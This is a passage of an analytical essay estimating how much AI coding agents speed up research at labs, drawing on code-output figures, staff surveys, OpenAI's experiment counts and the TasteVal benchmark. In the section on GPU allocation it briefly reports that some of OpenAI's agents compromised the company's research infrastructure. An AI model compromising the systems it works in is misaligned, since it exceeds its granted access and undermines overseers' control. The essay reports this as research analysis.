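The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have as much of it as they can use. They would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them most of the week for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speedup produces the same amount. The effects cancel almost exactly for an eightfold rise, but would cancel less closely for a much larger or smaller one.

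If the elasticity were zero, each piece of research would need a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then only let researchers double the rest of their work, so they could use at most twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence against this limit. He also considers values below 0.5 implausible, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast.

AI probably speeds up writing a quick plotting script more than writing the code that controls a large training run. Kwa allowed for this by assuming that AI helps much less with high-stakes code and that one kind of code cannot easily replace the other. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, an eightfold rise in lines implies that low-stakes code became about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code less than three times as fast. Labour uplift is then 2.49, and it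 ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the divisions he finds plausible.

The estimate could fall further if AI writes wordier code. In METR's first trial, ten programmers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task with it. Kwa takes a rough middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 times and the uplift to about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he does not think later models are much wordier.

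The weakest assumption is that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. Kwa's colleagues at METR often have agents make things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project. People may also write more code because working with agents is fun. Suppose AI uses 1.5 times as many lines as a person would, and half of the code left after correcting for this does nothing for research. The eightfold rise then shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the uplift falls to 1.6. Neither supposition is extreme. The eightfold figure also covers everyone at Anthropic who merges code, including people who work on products.

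Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree, according to Kwa. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Both can be true, because progress depends on compute as well as labour.

### Doubts about what staff say

Ryan Greenblatt objected to the fourfold self-report in April, before Anthropic published its code figures. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that a fourfold labour uplift would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having each technical employee do four hours' work in every hour without it, including in meetings and while thinking. He thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

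He also complained that Anthropic had not said exactly what it asked or how long people had thought about their answers. "Four times as productive" might mean that they worked four times as fast, that the company would need four times as many people without AI, or that last week's work would have taken four weeks. Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many people, because people have to coordinate. Last week's work may also include many low-value tasks, such as building dashboards.

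Anthropic partly answers this in its June account by specifying what kinds of projects the estimate covers and conceding that the estimate is probably too high. But "somewhat lower" than four could mean three or two. METR also suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which exaggerates the gain.

Greenblatt and Kwa disagree less than it appears. They used different evidence, and Kwa's covers the whole second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's code output was still rising. Modest allowances for wordy and useless code would bring Kwa's figure down to Greenblatt's. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 fits the evidence from the first half of 2026 better than an uplift of four does.

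Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines an earlier survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, which covers everything from impossible to almost even odds. The wording revealed that Anthropic wanted to know whether it could rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant. METR also found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no, which METR expected it to correct.

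METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation, because progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the direction.

### What the extra code produces

Two large studies outside the AI labs measured more than the number of lines programmers wrote. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its programmers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes into the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 programmers. The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month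 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI does not account for all of the increase, since other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each programmer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when someone first used the tools and grew as they used them more. Its size is uncertain, because programmers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and other statistical methods put the average effect between 14% and 42%.

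The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes they later had to undo did not rise. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the additional code was worth.

The gain was 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, which took place on mature projects. Code for an AI experiment is often new, so researchers may gain more than programmers who maintain old software.

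Human review did not keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers came to cover 84% of pull requests. An AI lab would take a bigger risk if its staff stopped reading the code, because a bug can distort an experiment's result without anyone noticing.

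In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. The table shows how many times more the adopters produced, first for agents that work alongside the programmer, then for all tools combined, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version for people to use.

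| Measure of output | Agents working alongside the programmer | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Programmers made 180% more commits with all the tools together but only 30% more releases. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. The number of new apps also rose in four app marketplaces, but people did not use new apps any more than before. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still carry out, such as testing, polishing and reviewing.

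Agents that worked alongside programmers increased lines of code by almost the same factor as at Anthropic. Kwa's simple formula would convert that to a nearly threefold uplift, yet the programmers published only 20% more releases. The comparison is loose because many of the people on GitHub coded only occasionally, and Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage gain, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as busy ones. Still, it shows that an eightfold rise in lines can come with a much smaller rise in finished software.

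Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, half the lowest value Kwa considers plausible. If research worked the same way, Kwa's model could explain the eightfold rise in code only if coding at Anthropic were roughly 270 times as fast and staff spent less than 2% of their time on it. It is more plausible that much of the additional code is worth little. The two elasticities measure slightly different things, though. Demirer and colleagues fitted theirs to data on autocomplete, and it describes the successive stages of publishing software. Kwa's describes how code combines with the rest of a researcher's work.

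Throwaway code for an experiment skips most of those stages. The number of experiments could therefore rise more like the number of commits or pull requests than the number of releases, as long as the lab has the chips to run them and people have time to interpret the results.

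## OpenAI's count of experiments in 2026

The argument that AI can accelerate its own research depends on researchers running more experiments, which lines of code and pull requests do not measure. OpenAI counts experiments directly. In September 2026 it published a report on how coding agents had changed its research that year, followed by an update in November. The September report uses "researcher" to mean anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

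### How much the agents work

At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median had risen to more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not its own costs. Most of the rise came after early July, when the median was still around $150 a day (Willison, 2026). Willison guesses that staff then gained access to the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

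By October median spending had reached $2,400 a day, and the top tenth had reached $23,000. Emberson fitted a trend to the spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. The median's rise from $600 to $2,400 in two months matches that rate of roughly one doubling a month.

OpenAI also measures how long the agents run, counting eight hours of one agent's running time as an agent-workday. Until June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October they ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per working day for someone with a five-day week, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*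 (2026).

The August figure measures how long agents run, not how much research they produce, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full agent-workday, while another may do a person's full day of work in an hour.

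### More experiments and more chips

OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. The number rose during 2026 and reached a record in August, while researchers increasingly used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Code per contributor also rose several-fold at both OpenAI and Anthropic compared with the years before 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

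OpenAI warns that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this makes it hard to isolate the agents' share of the increase. The smaller of the two invented labs, where staff and chips each allowed exactly 100 experiments a month, illustrates the difficulty. The table shows how many experiments it would run each month if it adopted agents, doubled its compute, or did both.

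| Labour for each experiment | 500,000 GPU-hours | 1,000,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, without agents | 100 | 100 |
| 10 hours, with agents | 100 | 200 |

Neither change alone increases the number of experiments, but together they double it. Someone who saw both happen at once could credit the whole increase to either the agents or the chips.

The correlation with Codex use doesn't show that agents caused the rise in experiments, since compute also rose over the same months. Comparing researchers who had the same compute but adopted agents at different times would be more informative. The count also includes every experiment equally, so ten small runs that an agent starts overnight add ten times as much to the total as one large run that answers a more important question.

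If the additional experiments are useful, OpenAI's models should improve faster. The company has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, the two versions use different benchmarks, and growth in compute could explain it as easily as the agents could.

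### Where the GPUs went in August

OpenAI's report contains a better clue about compute, from an unplanned disruption. In July the company discovered that some of its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down part of its training systems and restored that part under tighter rules. Reinforcement learning then used much less compute while teams adapted. On 7 August, OpenAI added further rules because of early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and work on Astra-class models had to move to more secure systems.

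In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply how the GPUs divided beforehand. If A is the original allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to the others, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.9 times A. For every 100 GPUs in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the change was roughly as follows.

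| Models | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Within a week, researchers had found other uses for nearly all the GPUs they could no longer use for Astra. Either they had runs waiting or they quickly thought of some. One would expect this if the lab had already been using almost all its compute. If many GPUs had been idle, the work on other models would already have had all the chips it needed.

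However, the evidence for a chip shortage is weaker than it looks, because the rules freed people as well as GPUs. Researchers who couldn't work on Astra had time for other work, so activity would have shifted to other models even in a lab with spare chips but too few staff. Activity may also have been recovering from the July shutdown regardless of the rules, which would account for some of the 17.2%.

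The figures show even less about the value of the new work. A GPU costs money whether or not it is used, so a team will use it even if the best available run is worth little. The allocation would look the same if the substitute runs were worth a fifth as much as the Astra runs. In the weeks before 7 August, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments had gone to testing safety and security improvements rather than to ordinary research.

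The shift may have contributed to August's record number of experiments. If the other models were smaller than Astra, the same GPUs could run more experiments on them.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

For its November update, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

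The headcount answer gives an estimate of labour uplift. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would get as much done as the full team without agents, then each person produces 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much with agents. That is near the bottom of the 1.5 to 2.5 range that fits the evidence from Anthropic.

The compute answer helps to convert this into a pace of research. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the pace is K^a × L^(1−a), where K is compute and L is labour. If losing 30% of compute is as bad as losing 40% of labour, then:

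0.7^a = 0.6^(1−a)

This gives a weight on compute of about 0.59. Losing either would reduce the pace to 81% of its previous level, so having agents makes research about 1.23 times as fast. The calculation is only as good as people's guesses about a hypothetical trade, and it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Still, it shows how a labour uplift of two-thirds can speed up research by less than a quarter.

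The compute answer is also hard to reconcile with the idea that experiments already used every GPU-hour. If they did, and agents only saved researchers' time, keeping the agents would not be worth giving up any compute. However, the answer may partly reflect how comfortable researchers find working with agents. METR's second trial ran into trouble because many programmers did not want to go back to working without AI, regardless of its effect on their output.

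### Which parts of research the agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research, using a classification from Epoch AI. The table adds findings from the November update, including how often agents complete tasks without help.

| Phase | What it covers | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | High-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
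| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | People had most of the main ideas behind recent models |
| Build | Code and datasets | Agents complete 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Agents complete 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 35% in launching them |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Agents complete 58% of tasks |
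| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Agents complete 69% of tasks |

Between January and August, agents' output grew in every phase. Code remained the largest category, but technical help and run monitoring also grew noticeably. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. An agent that answers immediately removes a delay in running experiments, even if it can't suggest what to test.

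The small share for planning is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Choosing between two experiments may take one sentence, while building either one may take thousands of lines of code. Planning would therefore be a small share of the tokens even if agents made half the decisions.

The September report also estimated how often agents succeeded at tasks of different difficulty, which OpenAI judged by how long a person would need. It used a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Research acceleration: the view inside OpenAI*. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether the agent had succeeded, and left out cases with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose across the difficulty levels, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour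 tasks needed at least one human intervention.

An intervention could be a ten-minute correction in a task that would otherwise take all day, so using the agent would still save most of that time. But someone has to notice the problem, and a researcher running 16 agents at once has little attention for each. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 running at their busiest times in October.

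The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, but it would understate any improvement if they began to delegate harder tasks.

### The "research intern"

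OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By this definition, a person still has to decide which question is worth asking and turn it into a well-defined task. The definition also doesn't set a success rate or limit how often people may step in, so a system that completed a third of such tasks, with several corrections, could qualify. OpenAI says that it met the goal by its own measurements. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

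In the November update, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. This supports the claim that agents are valuable assistants, but it doesn't show that they could replace an engineer who also has the newest model.

### Debugging research experiments

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more controlled test of one part of the work. OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had originally taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. That was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, a category in its rules for managing dangerous abilities.

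Chan and colleagues list the remaining failures among the weaknesses of current systems, since experienced people can solve these problems. The comparison somewhat favours people, because OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had already fixed. The test therefore leaves out any bugs that the researchers could not fix but a model might have found.

Catching bugs early also saves GPU time, but the test does not measure that saving. Finding the cause of a known failure is easier than being the first to notice that a run is going wrong.

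The same system card includes a direct test, on a tiny scale, of whether a model can save compute. The model gets one GPU and must cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a target score. The best human solution cuts the time by 72%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that success on this test does not show that a model can design and run the training of a frontier model.

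### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

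Two such accounts are weak evidence, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges in conversation. Most staff still thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas were worth testing, and some complained of "AI slop" that needed close checking before anyone used it in a larger run. One pre-training researcher agreed that people were better at picking ideas, but had no confidence that this would last.

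## TasteVal: AI and human experts choosing experiments with the same compute

OpenAI's staff could be wrong to think they judge ideas better than the agents do, as METR's programmers were wrong about how much time AI saved them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got better evidence in *TasteVal* by comparing AI models with human experts directly. They gave both the same research problems, the same programmer and the same amount of compute, and measured which needed less compute to reach a given result.

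*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is picking the mountain to climb, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. TasteVal tests only tactical taste. The research problem is already chosen, and the AI and human experts decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one. If the first premise is right, AI is no help with these decisions.

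### Separating the ideas from the code

A model can do badly on an ordinary benchmark of AI research because it had a poor idea or because it wrote a faulty program. Jaffe and Sherburn separate these causes by splitting the work. The model or person under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and cannot write or run the code. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether a person or a model wrote the instructions.

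The Coder must not contribute ideas. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. Its reports may not interpret a result or suggest a next step, and other AI models check the messages in both directions.

Each run gets a single H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, and ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only one experiment can run at a time. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can plan at length between experiments. After each attempt the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a second set whose scores stay hidden.

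Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the eight tasks and have not published them, so the answers cannot be in models' training data. The tasks include selecting training data, training small language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. They published one other task, which they left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average error in predicting text, and every language counts equally. But the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

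An obvious first experiment gives each language a ninth of the total, which means going through the Zulu text between four and five times. Later choices are harder, and every guess takes GPU time to check. The Researcher has to decide whether a fifth pass through the Zulu text helps more than new text in Turkish, and how much of the spam and boilerplate to cut.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their task's field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model ran each task six times, and its average score was compared with that baseline.

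### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which for any given score is:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs ÷ GPU-hours the model needs

If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The model's choice of experiments has the same effect as doubling the expert's GPU time.

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of their final scores. In the example, that was the expert's. If the model's final score is lower and the expert passes it after 10 hours, the multiplier is the expert's 10 hours divided by the model's 40, or 0.25.

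TasteVal averages the results with a geometric mean, first over a model's runs and then over the tasks. A model that is four times as efficient as the expert on half the tasks and equal to the expert on the rest would score 2. Results for individual tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, so an average over eight tasks is imprecise.

The measure also works poorly for models far from the expert's level, because a very weak model never reaches the expert's first score and a very strong one gets no credit for exceeding the expert's best. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in release date. They convert the results into expert units using models that can be compared with two of these references. The newest models are compared with Opus 5.0, so their figures are partly indirect. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead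 compared every model directly with the experts, the recent rate of improvement hardly changed.

### The best model against the best expert

The table gives the results for some of the 20 models in the main comparison. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the expert's final score.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score after the full budget |
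|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
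| Best human expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's compute, and it is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It declined one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier on the other seven was almost the same, at 2.25. An average run cost $282, including the Coder and the GPU, which is about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's run, most of which was salary.

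Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2, although the data would also fit a change at a neighbouring release. The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's multiplier, because all the models attempted the same eight tasks, and an unusual task tends to shift all their results together.

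Final scores grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no clear acceleration at the end.

### How efficiency can grow faster than scores

The two trends can differ because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the compute doubles, reaching 0.7 after 5 GPU-hours and 1.0 after 40. Models that use all 40 GPU-hours would then get these multipliers.

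| Model's final score | Hours the expert needs to match it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the score rises by 43% and the multiplier rises eightfold. Similarly, in the actual results, the final score rose by 63% and the multiplier rose about eightfold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5.

Above the expert's level, the trends can diverge further, because a model may reach the expert's score sooner without finishing much higher. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 78% higher than Opus 5.0's, but its final score is only 3% higher.

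For a lab that is short of chips, the compute multiplier is the more useful of the two measures, since it shows how much GPU time good choices can replace. But if doubling the compute would improve a result only slightly, a multiplier of 2 brings the same slight improvement. Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, but with the full budget its improvement over the naive solution was 14% larger than theirs. A doubling of the multiplier every three months therefore doesn't mean that research becomes twice as productive every three months.

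### Combining known methods

A model could do well on TasteVal by having original ideas or by applying known ones sensibly. To find out which, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A submission counted as tuned if it followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, as composed if it combined published methods in a new way, and as modified if it changed the structure of at least one of them. It counted as invented only if it had a component that was not in the literature.

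None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. Most submissions were tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and composed in better runs.

The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The absence of invention is therefore no evidence that people choose better experiments than models do, but it does mean that TasteVal rewards skilful use of known methods. Forty hours on one GPU may not be enough for much else. Such work resembles the incremental progress that Favaro and Clark describe at Anthropic. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further gains require more original ideas.

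### Noise and hopeless runs

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result held up.

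The risk grows with the number of ideas tested. Suppose repeat runs typically differ from their average by 0.02, and a researcher tries ten changes that do nothing. The best of the ten will, on average, score about 0.03 above the true level by chance. Someone who never measured the noise would adopt that change as an improvement. TasteVal's tasks have little noise by design, so the habit hurt the models' results less there than it might in a lab. The habit could also be harder to fix in larger experiments, because repeating a run that takes a week on thousands of GPUs is expensive.

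People were also quicker to cancel bad experiments. In the best human attempts, experts cancelled about five experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one, usually because of a bug. This is partly because Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Stopping a hopeless run early is one of the simplest ways to save compute, but the models rarely did this. They still beat the experts, which suggests that stopping such runs sooner could raise their multipliers further.

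Newer models use the whole budget better. Fable 5.1 improved its result after the first 30 GPU-hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings.

### When nobody supplies the score

In TasteVal, the Researcher gets a reliable score for every attempt, but researchers at a lab often have to devise their own measure of progress and may choose a bad one. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks so that the Researcher was told that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and received no scores during the run.

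| Model | Multiplier on the original four tasks | Multiplier with the score hidden | Share that remained | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% | 19% to 104% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% | 13% to 110% |

Both models lost at least half their efficiency, but there were only four tasks and both intervals include 100%, so the fall could be due to chance. The experts could see the scores and would presumably also have done worse without them, so these figures probably understate how well the models compare with people in the same position.

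When the score was missing, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble what it thought the hidden data contained. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. Devising a good measure is part of research taste, and on this evidence the newer model was better at it. However, the experiment gives no sign that models are improving faster or slower at work without a score than at work with one, since both lost a similar proportion when the score was removed.

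### More thinking for each experiment

A Researcher can also save GPU time by thinking harder before using it. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. In these runs the model often wrote numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It also read more widely in the literature.

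On the six tasks used for this comparison, the extra thinking made Opus 5.0 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with compute and raised the total cost of a run by 53%. The efficiency gain is uncertain because its interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1. But Opus 5.0's multiplier also rose with reasoning effort, from 0.58 at low to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. How hard a model thinks about an experiment seems to matter a good deal, and a lab that is short of chips for experiments could spend more on thinking.

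If a model could predict the result of an experiment, the lab would not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models could do this, using 1,173 experiments from earlier TasteVal runs. Each model read an experiment's description and the scores of the experiments before it, then predicted that experiment's score. An error of 1 means the prediction was off by as much as scores in that run typically changed from one experiment to the next.

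Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because scores vary randomly between runs. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. But the average error falls by only about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would not close 90% of the gap until late 2030. This is much slower than the growth of the multiplier, which doubles every three months, so most of the recent gain in efficiency probably comes from something other than predicting scores, such as proposing better experiments.

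### From one GPU to a lab

TasteVal is much closer to real research than a quiz about research is, but several of its conditions favour AI. Scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes. A run never needs more than one GPU, and nobody has to coordinate with colleagues. TasteVal also avoids a problem raised by one of Forethought's interviewees, that small models can be a poor guide to large ones.

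The compute in TasteVal is also serial, since each experiment finishes before the next begins. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same GPU, not in the same time on half as many GPUs. Someone who runs 40 experiments one after another can learn from each before choosing the next, but a lab that runs 40 at once has to choose them all in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' advantage is probably growing faster in parallel work than in serial work, but they have not measured this.

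Splitting the Researcher from the Coder, another possible source of distortion, seems not to have mattered much, although people who write their own code often notice things that a report leaves out. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when the jobs were divided. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, with no clear gain in efficiency. Easier coding let it try more experiments without helping it choose better ones, as someone who doubts the value of coding agents would expect.

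Other conditions may make the models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to tune the software around the models, and a lab could afford many runs by a model for the price of one by an expert. AI companies also may not have trained their models directly for this skill yet. They could do so using problems that can be scored quickly, which avoid the late feedback that Paleka thinks makes it hard to train models to have good ideas.

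Differences between the benchmark and real research could greatly change how much the smaller of the two invented labs gains from AI's choice of experiments. The lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, from which it gets 10 improvements. If the full multiplier of 2.3 carried over to real research, letting AI choose the experiments would help as much as having enough chips for 230, and the lab would find 23 improvements. The lab would find only 11 or 12 if the multiplier were half as large, as it might be when nobody supplies a score, or if it were at the bottom of Opus 5.5's confidence interval.

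On well-defined problems with a quick and reliable score, the best model chooses experiments better than the best of the experts who tried, so the claim that AI gives no help in choosing them is wrong there. Even a model that only matches an average expert could help, because at a thirtieth of the cost it could take on many of the small questions that labs' best researchers don't have time for. The experts had to work without AI, so TasteVal doesn't measure how well people and models choose together. Most researchers at AI companies now work with models, and the combination might do better than either alone.

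A narrower version of the premise survives, in which people still have to choose the problems and decide what counts as progress. To extend their trend to forecasts of AI progress, Jaffe and Sherburn have to assume that these skills improve as fast as the ones they measured. A study in political science gives some reason to doubt this assumption. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

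In *Import AI 476* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5, treats TasteVal and recent AI results in mathematics as signs of growing creativity. He now thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). TasteVal supports his view of how quickly models are learning to experiment. It is weaker evidence of creativity, because Fable 5.0 could trace everything in the submissions to the literature.

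## Three other tests of research judgement, and why they disagree

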